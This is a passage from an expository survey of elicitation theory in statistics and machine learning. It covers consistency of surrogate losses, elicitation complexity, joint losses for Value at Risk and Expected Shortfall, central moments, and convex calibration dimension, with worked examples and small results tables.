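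Indirect elicitation is not enough when reports consist of two numbers. In the counterexample, the report (0, 0) is optimal whenever p₃ = ½, and answer 2 is correct whenever p₁ ≤ p₃. Answer 2 is therefore correct whenever (0, 0) is optimal, although answer 1 is also correct at (½, 0, ½). If p₁ increases slightly from there at the expense of p₃, only answer 1 is correct, and the optimal reports get arbitrarily close to (0, 0) as the increase shrinks. These reports must link to answer 1, but they are also nearly optimal at (0, ½, ½), where only answer 2 is correct.

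This cannot happen under a stronger condition, which requires all distributions with the same optimal report to have exactly the same set of correct answers. Khurana and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for consistency, and also necessary if the loss is strongly convex for each outcome. No polyhedral loss satisfies it, so polyhedral losses need a different test from strongly convex ones.

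### When the model is too simple

Consistency in the usual sense assumes that the model can represent any function. A simple model may be able to represent the best decisions but not the probabilities behind them. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2026) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂. The label y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1, and x₁ is normal with mean yx₂ and standard deviation x₂. The probability that y = 1 given x₁ and x₂ is 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁/x₂)).

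Suppose that missing a 1 is five times as bad as a false alarm. The best rule is then to answer 1 when its probability is at least 1/6. This happens when x₁ is at least about −0.80x₂, so the boundary is a sloping straight line. Because the data are symmetric, a linear model trained with cross entropy (the logarithmic loss) gives x₂ no weight, and its boundary is vertical. Changing the threshold moves that line sideways but can't tilt it. A hinge loss that weights the two errors 5 to 1 leads to the sloping line.

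Finocchiaro and colleagues prove that embeddings remain consistent when some model in the class makes the best decisions after linking and when the class can closely approximate the linked answers. Cost-weighted cross entropy can fail under similar conditions. In their experiments, they trained linear models on 500 examples at a time. The table shows the average cost of the decisions over 100 runs.

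| Data | Cross entropy | Cross entropy with threshold search | Embedding | Weighted cross entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.353 | 0.364 |
| German credit, two classes | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| Student performance, three classes | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.782 |
| Diabetes, three classes | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.716 | 0.746 |

The embedding clearly beat ordinary cross entropy on the two-class problems, but on the three-class problems the difference was within sampling error. With more training data, the versions of cross entropy did better than the embedding on the diabetes data. With a four-layer neural network, the embedding was still the best or close to it, but its advantage was smaller.

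## 2008 to 2026: how many numbers a forecaster must report

A client can compute the variance from the means of Y and Y², and can compute any property from a report of the whole distribution. In 2008 Lambert, Pennock and Shoham began to study how many numbers the forecaster must report. Frongillo and Kash built a general theory of this in a paper that first appeared in 2015 and came out in a journal in 2021.

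The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest k for which some loss elicits a list of k numbers from which a link function can compute the property. A property can have complexity 1 without being elicitable. For example, the square of the mean is 1 if the outcome is certain to be −1 and also if it is certain to be 1, but it is 0 for the even mixture, so its level sets are not convex and no loss elicits it. A client can still ask for the mean and square the answer.

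### Hiding a distribution in one number

Without a further restriction, almost every property would have complexity 1. The values of P(Y ≤ x) at rational x determine a distribution on the real line, and these values form a countable list. A single real number can encode such a list. For example, alternating the decimal digits of 0.31 and 0.52 gives 0.3512. The client could ask for the code, decode it into a distribution and apply a proper scoring rule. This scheme elicits the whole distribution with one number, but it is useless in practice because a tiny change in the distribution can change the code sharply.

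Frongillo and Kash therefore restrict which reports are allowed. In their broadest class, a list of k numbers must have an identification function with k components, whose expected values are all zero exactly when the list is correct. Each component gives one linear equation in the probabilities. With n outcomes the simplex has n − 1 dimensions, so a level set that contains a distribution with no zero probabilities has at least n − 1 − k dimensions. Each level set of the code number is a single distribution, so one equation cannot identify the code number if there are three or more outcomes. A list of n − 1 numbers is always enough, because it can give all the probabilities but one.

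In 2008, Lambert, Pennock and Shoham used a different restriction, under which a loss must be able to elicit each number in the list separately. The choice of restriction can greatly change how many reports are needed, for example when a client wants the probability of the most likely of n outcomes. Frongillo and Kash widen their class slightly to allow reports from a finite list, and then two reports suffice, the most likely outcome and its probability. Under the 2008 definition, the same property needs n − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to specify the whole distribution.

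### Two numbers for the variance

The loss (r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)² elicits the mean of Y and the mean of Y². For the parcel with delays of 0, 1 or 8 days, the two means are 2.1 and 13.3, so the variance is 13.3 − 2.1² = 8.89.

One identifiable number is not enough to determine the variance. Suppose one did so on the triangle of distributions over the three delays. The distributions that share a value of this number are the solutions of one linear equation, so every distribution inside the triangle lies on a line segment where the number, and therefore the variance, is constant. The mean and the mean of Y² change at constant rates with the position t along this segment. If the mean changes at rate h, the variance contains the term −h²t², so h must be zero. The mean is then constant, and since the variance is too, so is the mean of Y². These two means are b + 8c and b + 64c, where b and c are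 the probabilities of 1 and 8 days, so together they determine the distribution. The segment would then be a single point, which is a contradiction.

### Expected Shortfall and Value at Risk

The best-known application comes from banking. Let Y be a bank's profit on a given day, with losses as negative numbers. The Value at Risk at level α is the α-quantile of Y. The Expected Shortfall, another name for the conditional value at risk, is the average of Y over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Value at Risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are, and it can make a combined portfolio look riskier than its parts. Expected Shortfall avoids both problems, but Stefan Weber in 2006 and Gneiting's paper on point forecasts showed that no loss function elicits it.

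An example with α = 0.1 shows why. A guaranteed loss of 10 has an Expected Shortfall of −10. A loss of 20 with probability 0.05, and no loss otherwise, has the same Expected Shortfall, because the worst tenth is half −20 and half 0. In an equal mixture of the two distributions, the worst tenth contains −20 with probability 0.025 and −10 with probability 0.075, so the Expected Shortfall is −12.5 and the level set for −10 is not convex.

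Some researchers took this as a serious objection to the measure. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) argues that one cannot evaluate forecasts of Expected Shortfall by comparing forecasting errors, because no loss defines the error. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) had already suggested a workaround. Once the quantile is known, Expected Shortfall is the mean of the outcomes beyond it, which squared error can elicit. This two-step procedure left open whether one loss could elicit both numbers at once.

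Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found a whole family of such losses in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, which came out in a journal in 2016. One of the simplest, for a reported quantile v and a reported Expected Shortfall e, is

L(v, e; y) = exp(e) · [e − v + (v − y)₊/α − 1],

where (·)₊ again replaces negative values by zero. To check it, define

m(v) = v − E(v − Y)₊/α.

The expected loss is then exp(e) · (e − m(v) − 1). Since exp(e) is positive, the best v maximizes m(v), whatever the value of e. The slope of m is 1 − P(Y ≤ v)/α, which is positive below the α-quantile and negative above it, so the maximum is at the quantile. There, m equals the average of the worst share α of outcomes, which is the Expected Shortfall. With the correct v, the slope of the expected loss in e is exp(e) · (e − Expected Shortfall). The expected loss is therefore lowest when both reports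 are correct. If the quantile is unique, no other pair of reports achieves this minimum.

Suppose a trading desk loses 2 million with probability 0.04, loses 0.5 million with probability 0.16 and otherwise gains 1 million. At α = 0.1, the Value at Risk is −0.5. The worst tenth consists of the 4% of outcomes at −2 and another 6% at −0.5, so the Expected Shortfall is −1.1.

| Reported Value at Risk | Reported Expected Shortfall | Expected loss |
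|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.1 | −0.333 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.243 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −0.257 |
| −1 | −1.1 | −0.233 |
| 0 | −1.1 | −0.166 |

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely had proposed a different joint loss in 2014. It works only if the Expected Shortfall stays above a fixed multiple of the Value at Risk, and they had proved only that the correct reports are a local minimum. Fissler and Ziegel confirmed that the minimum is global. They also corrected a claim in Osband's thesis that any loss for a list containing a quantile must be the sum of one loss for the quantile and another for the rest. No loss for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall splits like this, because the second part would then elicit Expected Shortfall by itself, which is impossible.

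### What bank supervisors could do with a joint loss

Supervisors traditionally test whether a bank's risk figures are correct, for instance by counting how often losses exceed the Value at Risk. Such tests don't require the risk measure to be elicitable. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, argue that supervisors should instead compare the bank's model with a standard one, which requires a loss function.

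In their simulation, each day's return is normal with variance 1 and a mean μ that changes from day to day. One model uses each day's μ, and the other uses only the long-run distribution of returns, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The second model's figures are correct on average over many days, so it tends to pass a traditional test even though the first model is much better. A comparison of average losses can detect the difference. When the bank used the better model, it passed each test in 87% to 94% of 10,000 simulated periods of 250 days.

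A comparison can also shift the burden of proof. The supervisor can accept the bank's model unless the data show that it is worse than the standard one, or reject it unless the data show that it is better. Fissler and colleagues liken the second rule to drug approval, where a company must show that its product works. They leave open which of the many joint losses a supervisor should use. The exponential loss above, for instance, weights errors differently if the bank reports in thousands instead of millions.

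### Bayes risks need one more number

The variance is the Bayes risk of squared error, which elicits the mean. Similarly, Expected Shortfall, with its sign reversed, is the Bayes risk of the loss (v − y)₊/α − v, which elicits the α-quantile. Frongillo and Kash proved that one can always elicit a Bayes risk together with the property its loss elicits.

Let L(a, y) be a loss that elicits a property Γ, and let B be its Bayes risk. Choose a function h that is positive and strictly decreasing, and let H be a function with slope h. The client asks for a value a of Γ and a value r of the Bayes risk, and charges

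H(r) + h(r) · (L(a, y) − r).

For a fixed a, let s be the expected value of L(a, Y). If h is smooth, the slope of the expected charge in r is h′(r)(s − r). Since h′ is negative, the slope is negative below s and positive above it, so the best r is s. The expected charge is then H(s), which increases with s because h is positive. The forecaster therefore chooses the correct value of Γ, which is the a that minimizes s, and reports the minimum, B, as r.

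With squared error and h(r) = exp(−r), this gives the loss exp(−r) · ((a − y)² − r − 1) for the mean and the variance. With the quantile loss and e = −r, it gives the joint loss for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall. Peter Grünwald's 1999 work on data compression contains the same idea, and *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* independently derives a similar result.

A more obvious loss for the mean and the variance, ((a − y)² − r)², does not work. If the outcome y is either 0 or 1, a forecaster who knows nothing about the probabilities can report a mean a of ½ and a variance r of ¼ and always have a loss of zero, because (a − y)² is ¼ for both outcomes.

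The theorem gives an upper bound of k + 1 numbers when Γ consists of k numbers. For the lower bound, if two distributions have different values of Γ, no single report is optimal for both, so the Bayes risk B of any mixture of them is strictly greater than the corresponding average of their Bayes risks. If two distributions have the same values for an elicitable list of numbers that determines B, so do all their mixtures, and B is the same for all of these distributions. The two distributions must then have the same value of Γ. Any elicitable list that determines B therefore also determines Γ.

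Frongillo and Kash need two conditions, besides an identification function for Γ, to show that k + 1 numbers are necessary. First, for some value of Γ, the possible distributions must be varied enough to move the k expected values of the identification function away from zero in every direction. Second, B must take more than one value among the distributions with that value of Γ. A list of only k identifiable numbers would then have the whole level set of Γ as one of its level sets, because k equations cannot define a smaller flat set inside it. The list would not determine B, because B varies on that set.

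The second condition can fail. The loss a² − 2ay elicits the mean, and its Bayes risk is minus the square of the mean. Anyone who knows the mean can compute this Bayes risk, so a forecaster has to report only one number instead of two.

Shannon's entropy, another extreme case, is the Bayes risk of the logarithmic loss, which elicits the whole distribution. To elicit the entropy, a forecaster must therefore report as many numbers as it takes to specify the distribution, which is n − 1 for n outcomes and infinitely many for a rich enough class of densities.

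Fissler and Ziegel proved that a weighted average of Expected Shortfalls at k different levels needs at most k + 1 numbers, the k quantiles and the average itself. The Bayes-risk theorem shows that it needs no fewer. Less is known about differences of Bayes risks, such as the average of all quantiles between two levels, which some analysts use as a compromise between Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall. Three numbers suffice for this average, but Frongillo and Kash could not say whether fewer would.

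### Central moments

The nth central moment is the mean of (Y − m)ⁿ, where m is the mean of Y. The second is the variance, and the third and fourth measure asymmetry and the weight of the tails. If the mean is known, the nth central moment is an ordinary expected value, so squared error elicits it. Frongillo and Kash show that when a property can be elicited once another is known, a single loss does not in general elicit both, although one does for Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall. With four outcomes, for example, p₁ + p₂p₃ is linear in the remaining probabilities once p₃ is known, but no twice-differentiable loss elicits it together with p₃.

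Two equations are enough to identify the mean m and the nth central moment c:

E(Y − m) = 0 and E[(Y − m)ⁿ − c] = 0.

The best known method for eliciting the nth central moment, however, was to ask for the means of Y, Y², …, Yⁿ, which takes n numbers. Frongillo and Kash conjectured in 2015 that no shorter identifiable list would do. Frongillo and Waggoner still listed the problem as open in 2024, noting that the main tools for lower bounds fail because two equations suffice for identification. Jia (2026), in *An Unbounded Gap Between Identification and Identifiable Elicitation*, proved the conjecture for any n + 1 distinct outcomes. By the theorem of Steinwart and colleagues, a continuous property that is a single number is usually elicitable if it is identifiable, and vice versa. For longer lists, Jia's theorem shows that the number of values needed for identification and the number needed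 for elicitation with an identifiable list can differ by any amount.

Take n = 4 and five possible outcomes. The means of Y, Y², Y³ and Y⁴, written m, M₂, M₃ and M₄, determine the distribution, so they can serve as its four coordinates. The fourth central moment is

M₄ − 4mM₃ + 6m²M₂ − 3m⁴.

Suppose that some loss elicits three or fewer identifiable numbers that determine the fourth central moment. Each level set of those numbers then contains at least a line segment, and the central moment is constant along it. If the mean changed at a rate h along the segment, the central moment would contain the term −3h⁴t⁴, where t is the position along the segment, so the mean must also be constant, as it was for the variance. With the mean m fixed, the formula for the central moment is linear in the other coordinates, so it is constant along the segment only if the segment is perpendicular to the vector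 (0, 6m², −4m, 1).

These constraints contradict each other only when the level sets must fit together under one convex function G, the negative of the Bayes risk. The slopes of G do not change along a level set. If G is twice differentiable, the symmetry of its second derivatives then implies that the slopes can change only in directions perpendicular to the level set. Jia proves a version of this without assuming that G, the loss or the reports are smooth. Near a suitable distribution, the slopes form a smooth surface, and the directions along the surface are exactly those perpendicular to the level sets.

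The first coordinate direction, (1, 0, 0, 0), is always one of these, because the mean is constant on every level set. We can therefore move along the surface in this direction without changing its other directions. As the slope changes, the mean m of the matching distribution takes a range of values, so the same set of directions must contain (0, 6m², −4m, 1) for every m in that range. Any three different values of m give three independent vectors, which together with (1, 0, 0, 0) span all four dimensions. A level set then has no direction in which to extend, so it is a single point. This contradicts the assumption that it contains a segment.

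Jia's result also holds for suitable classes of densities, and it implies that skewness needs three numbers and kurtosis four. Under their own definition, Lambert, Pennock and Shoham had found that skewness needs three and kurtosis three or four, and they conjectured four. Jia does not claim to settle their conjecture, because the two definitions allow different reports. The theorem also does not cover losses with several optimal reports.

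### Losses that use several observations

All these lower bounds assume that the loss depends on one outcome. If the client observes two independent draws, Y and Y′, from the same distribution, some properties can be elicited with fewer reported numbers. The variance equals half the mean of (Y − Y′)², so the loss (2r − (y − y′)²)² elicits it with one number, r.

The sum of the squared probabilities, called the squared norm of the distribution, benefits far more from a second observation. An ecologist might use it to measure how strongly a few species dominate a forest. With one observation, the forecaster must report n − 1 numbers, because the squared norm is a strictly convex function of the distribution. For 100 species that means 99 numbers, as many as the whole distribution requires. With two observations, one number is enough, because the squared norm is the probability that two random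 draws match. The client can score the report r by its squared distance from 1 when the draws match and from 0 when they differ.

The Gini deviation, half the mean of |Y − Y′|, is the Bayes risk of the continuous ranked probability score. That score elicits the whole distribution, so with one observation a forecaster must again report n − 1 numbers. Han, Wang and Wu (2025), in *Higher-order Gini indices*, give the two-observation loss (2r − |y − y′|)², which elicits the Gini deviation directly. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is the Gini deviation divided by the mean, and the loss r²y − r|y − y′| elicits it. For example, if a third of households earn 10, a third 20 and a third 60, the mean is 30 and the average of |Y − Y′| is 22.2. The expected loss is 30r² − 22.2r, which is lowest at the Gini coefficient, 0.37. Frongillo and Waggoner's 2024 survey left open how many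 numbers a forecaster must report to elicit the Gini coefficient with one observation.

Han and colleagues also replace the gap between two draws with the gap between the largest and smallest of n draws, divided by n. A loss that takes n observations elicits this measure. Since 2010, China, Canada and the United Kingdom have had similar Gini coefficients for household wealth, although the richest 1% hold a larger share in China. The ten-draw version is more sensitive to the extremes and ranks China as more unequal than the other two.

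For the fourth central moment, four independent draws make one number sufficient. The mean of

Y₁⁴ − 4Y₁³Y₂ + 6Y₁²Y₂Y₃ − 3Y₁Y₂Y₃Y₄

is exactly the fourth central moment, so squared error elicits it. The drawback is that independent draws are often unavailable. A weather forecaster, for instance, sees tomorrow's weather only once.

### The dimension of a convex surrogate

Designers of learning algorithms face a similar counting problem. They want a convex surrogate and link that are consistent for a discrete task, and the model must learn one output for each number in the surrogate's report. Harish Ramaswamy and Shivani Agarwal call the smallest possible number of outputs the task's convex calibration dimension. If the surrogate must also be a polyhedral loss that embeds the task's loss, the smallest number is the embedding dimension, which Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner studied in 2020.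 The embedding dimension is never smaller than the convex calibration dimension, since every embedding gives a consistent surrogate.

For n labels, n − 1 numbers always suffice for both, and sometimes this many are necessary. Suppose a convex loss with one reported number were consistent for guessing the most likely of sun, rain and snow. Take three forecasts, each nearly certain of a different label. Their best reports must be different numbers, since they link to different answers. Say the report for sun is the lowest, the report for rain is in the middle and the report for snow is the highest. At the report for rain, the expected loss is rising if sun is nearly certain and falling if snow is nearly certain. For some mixture of those two forecasts it is neither, so the report for rain is optimal for that mixture. The link maps this report to rain, which is the wrong answer because rain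 is very unlikely under every such mixture. The same argument works whichever report is in the middle, so the task needs two numbers.

Other tasks need far fewer than n − 1 numbers. When the forecaster can abstain for a loss of ½, the surrogate with binary codes uses only about log₂ n. This reduction matters most when an answer has many parts. For example, there are 2²⁰ ways to label each of 20 pixels as object or background, so the general construction would need more than a million numbers.

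Frongillo and Waggoner consider the lack of tools for lower bounds perhaps the most glaring gap in this area. The bounds for the variance, Bayes risks and central moments rely on identification functions. Convex losses with corners can elicit properties that have no identification function, which is why Frongillo and Kash could not extend their results to general convex losses.

The one-number case is the best understood. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner found that one number is enough for an embedding if the answers can be ordered so that a single straight cut across the simplex separates each answer from the next. Such an order exists for the median and for ranges of the mean delay, but not for the most likely of three labels.

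With a polyhedral loss, the optimal report still jumps when the distribution crosses a boundary. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* therefore requires reports to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution. This requirement is motivated by calibration, which means that a model's reports are correct on average among all the cases that receive the same report. It is easier to measure how far a model is from calibration when nearby reports have similar meanings. For reports of d numbers, the observations needed for an accuracy of ε grow roughly as 1/ε^(d+2), so at an accuracy of 0.1 each additional number multiplies the data needed by ten.

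The paper proves that one smooth number is enough if the answers have an order of this kind and successive boundaries stay a positive distance apart. In one of its examples, the boundaries between three answers are f = 0 and g = 0, where f = 3p₂ + 2p₃ − p₁ and g = 2p₁ + p₂ − 3p₃. Both f and g are positive inside the middle cell, and they are never both zero on the triangle. The ratio f/(f + g) therefore rises smoothly from 0 at the first boundary to 1 at the second, and the link maps it to the answer. One of the paper's two constructions uses ratios of this kind.

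The median of three ordered outcomes fails the condition on distances. Its two boundaries meet where the lowest and highest outcomes each have probability ½, so near that point an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities would have to move the report from one cut point to the other. The paper leaves open how many smooth numbers a task needs when one is not enough.
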